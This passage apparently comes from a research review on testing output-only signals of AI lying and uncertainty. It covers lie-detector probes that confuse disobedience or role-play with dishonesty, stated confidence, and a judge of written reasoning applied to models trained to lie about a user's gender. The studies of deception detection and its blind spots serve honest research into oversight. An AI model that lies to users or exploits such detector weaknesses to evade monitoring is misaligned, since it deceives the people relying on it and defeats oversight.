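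| Claim about an output-only signal | Tests it should pass |
|---|---|
| It differs on average between two states | Trivial baselines and checked ground truth |
| It identifies individual cases in one known model | All of the above, plus alternate wordings and realistic base rates |
| It identifies individual cases in a new model | All of the above, plus unseen models |
| It measures uncertainty or lying itself | All of the above, plus specificity against neighbouring states |

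A trivial baseline is a method too simple to detect the hidden state. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) describes one built from six features of an answer, such as its length and number of negative words. Without seeing the question, it distinguished true from false answers in TruthfulQA with an AUROC of 0.715. On HaluEval QA, a set of correct and made-up answers, it reached 0.973, largely because the made-up answers averaged 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3. A truth detector that scores 0.75 on TruthfulQA's own answers is therefore only slightly better than this baseline, although it looks far better than guessing.

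Namjoo and colleagues also removed the TruthfulQA questions whose answers were easiest to tell apart in this way. The baseline's AUROC fell to 0.528 on the remaining 476 of 790 questions, so researchers can repair some datasets without writing new ones.

A signal is specific if it responds to the intended state and not to similar ones. For lying, the similar states include honest mistakes, role-play and following instructions. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* shows how badly a detector can do on this test. The researchers collected true answers from models in their ordinary role and false answers from the same models playing characters such as a flat-earther. The Did-You-Lie probe separated the two with an AUROC of 0.901 on Llama 3.3 70B, but the prompts also differed. When both kinds of answer followed the same character prompt, the AUROC fell to 0.328, which means the probe tended to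 give true answers higher lie scores than false ones.

Whether this counts as a mistake depends on the definition of lying, since a flat-earther who says that the Earth is round is arguably lying. A test without characters is easier to interpret. The model had to put its answer to a sum in square brackets, and the researchers supplied either a wrong answer in square brackets or the right answer in round brackets. Nearly all the earlier probes gave the wrong answers higher truthfulness scores, so they seem to have learned to detect disobedience along with dishonesty.

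A new probe trained on examples in which obedience and truth conflicted scored 0.976 with the shared character prompt and 1.000 on the test with brackets. Training on the right contrasts can therefore fix a known confound. But on another model, Gemma 4 31B, the Did-You-Lie probe passed the test with brackets and two similar tests almost perfectly, yet scored only 0.171 with the shared character prompt. Some other confound, which the researchers have not identified, must have caused the low score.

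### Applying the tests to stated confidence

Stated confidence is inconsistent across wordings. In the audit by Ghosh and colleagues, confidence expressed as a number, as a verbal label and as a decision to answer or pass barely agreed, though these are arguably quite different tasks. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) describes a fairer test, which keeps the question and answer fixed and asks either how likely the answer is to be right or how likely it is to be wrong. A model that answers 90% to the first question should answer 10% to the second.

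The same study shows why researchers need to check the ground truth. Automatic marking gave DeepSeek Flash 86 out of 100 on a set of trivia questions. On review, the researchers found that 4 of the 14 answers marked wrong were right, and they excluded another question because its answer was disputed. More than a third of the apparent errors were unreliable. Any confidence the model expressed in those four answers would have counted against it unfairly. Ghosh and colleagues had people check 200 marks and found five errors, all of them correct maths answers that the software rejected.

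One useful trivial baseline is a guess based only on the difficulty of the question set. In Ghosh's audit, some of the resolution of rescaled confidence probably came from differences in difficulty. Lee's results suggest that stated confidence would also fail on unseen models, since one model that stated 88% confidence gave far fewer right answers than another that stated 67%.

Specificity is also a problem, because a model may be strongly committed to an answer that is unlikely to be right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) states its conclusion in its title. If that holds generally, stated confidence could help predict whether a model will stick to an answer but be less useful for deciding whether to believe it.

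Stated confidence therefore supports at most a narrow claim. Someone with enough checked answers can find out how often a model is right when it states "90%" confidence, but only for one version of that model, with a fixed wording and task. They would need to check again after an update or a change in the difficulty of the questions.

### Applying the tests to a judge of written reasoning

Cooney and colleagues' judge does better on unseen models. They used a general language model, did not train it on examples from the models it judged, and chose its cut-off without tuning it to the data. This is close to the fixed model that Khalsa and colleagues recommend. But the judge did badly on some older models without written reasoning, so a user would have to know in advance which kind of model they had.

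The test on prompted lies provides little evidence about specificity. Cooney and colleagues kept only questions that a model normally answered correctly, so almost all the honest replies must have been true and the lies false. Someone who looked up the answers could have got a nearly perfect score without detecting any dishonesty. Adding honest mistakes would show whether a detector can distinguish them from lies, and looking up the answers would be a good trivial baseline. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) similarly criticizes older honesty benchmarks for often failing to separate ignorance from deception.

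One set of questions for the models trained to lie allows a different shortcut, because the topic of each question reveals its label. The set contains 78 questions about the user's gender, which the models should lie about, and 80 about other matters, which they should answer honestly. The judge did not learn from these labels, but it might still rate a denial about gender as more suspicious than a denial about hair colour. Showing the judge the questions and final answers without the reasoning would help measure this.

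Cooney and colleagues tested alternate wordings for the Did-You-Lie probe. Asking whether the last answer was honest or truthful, instead of whether it was a lie, lowered the median balanced accuracy only from 0.82 to 0.79. For one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, it fell from 0.82 to about 0.75. The judge's instructions need to be tested in the same way, because small changes could alter how often it gives a score of 8 or more.

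The way the researchers selected training examples probably inflated the judge's score on the trained liars. Even without that problem, the judge could raise too many false alarms to be practical as an automatic alarm for rare lies. It could still help an auditor decide which transcripts to read first, which is the weak standard.

### Whether models have a stable state to detect

The comparison with psychiatry may mislead because a patient has a continuing mental life and a language model may not. Smith and colleagues argue that model beliefs depend far more on context than those of people or animals. If they are right, there may be no belief behind a model's words for researchers to find.

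Smith and colleagues also point out that a system's deceptive answers need not share any internal feature. They imagine a program that stores a complete table of questions and replies. Some of the replies might look like strategic deception to an outsider, but the program would store and retrieve them in the same way as honest ones. Language models are not lookup tables, but they may produce different kinds of deception in different ways.

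The carry-over condition requires only that researchers can establish what state the model was in when it answered, without relying on the signal they want to test. The state doesn't have to be permanent. Psychiatrists also study states that come and go, such as a depressed mood or an episode of psychosis, and a marker can be useful even if the patient is well a month later. A model's uncertainty about a question can be defined for one exact prompt, even if another prompt would change it.

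This reply works less well for lying, because a prompt may change a belief that researchers found in another conversation. If it does, the label "lie" is wrong, and a detector that calls the answer honest may be right. Evidence of the belief from the same conversation reduces this risk, but the false answer could still come from a fixed habit. If such a habit predicts the model's answers as well as any belief does, there is no good reason to call the false ones lies, and a lie detector's score on them has no clear meaning.
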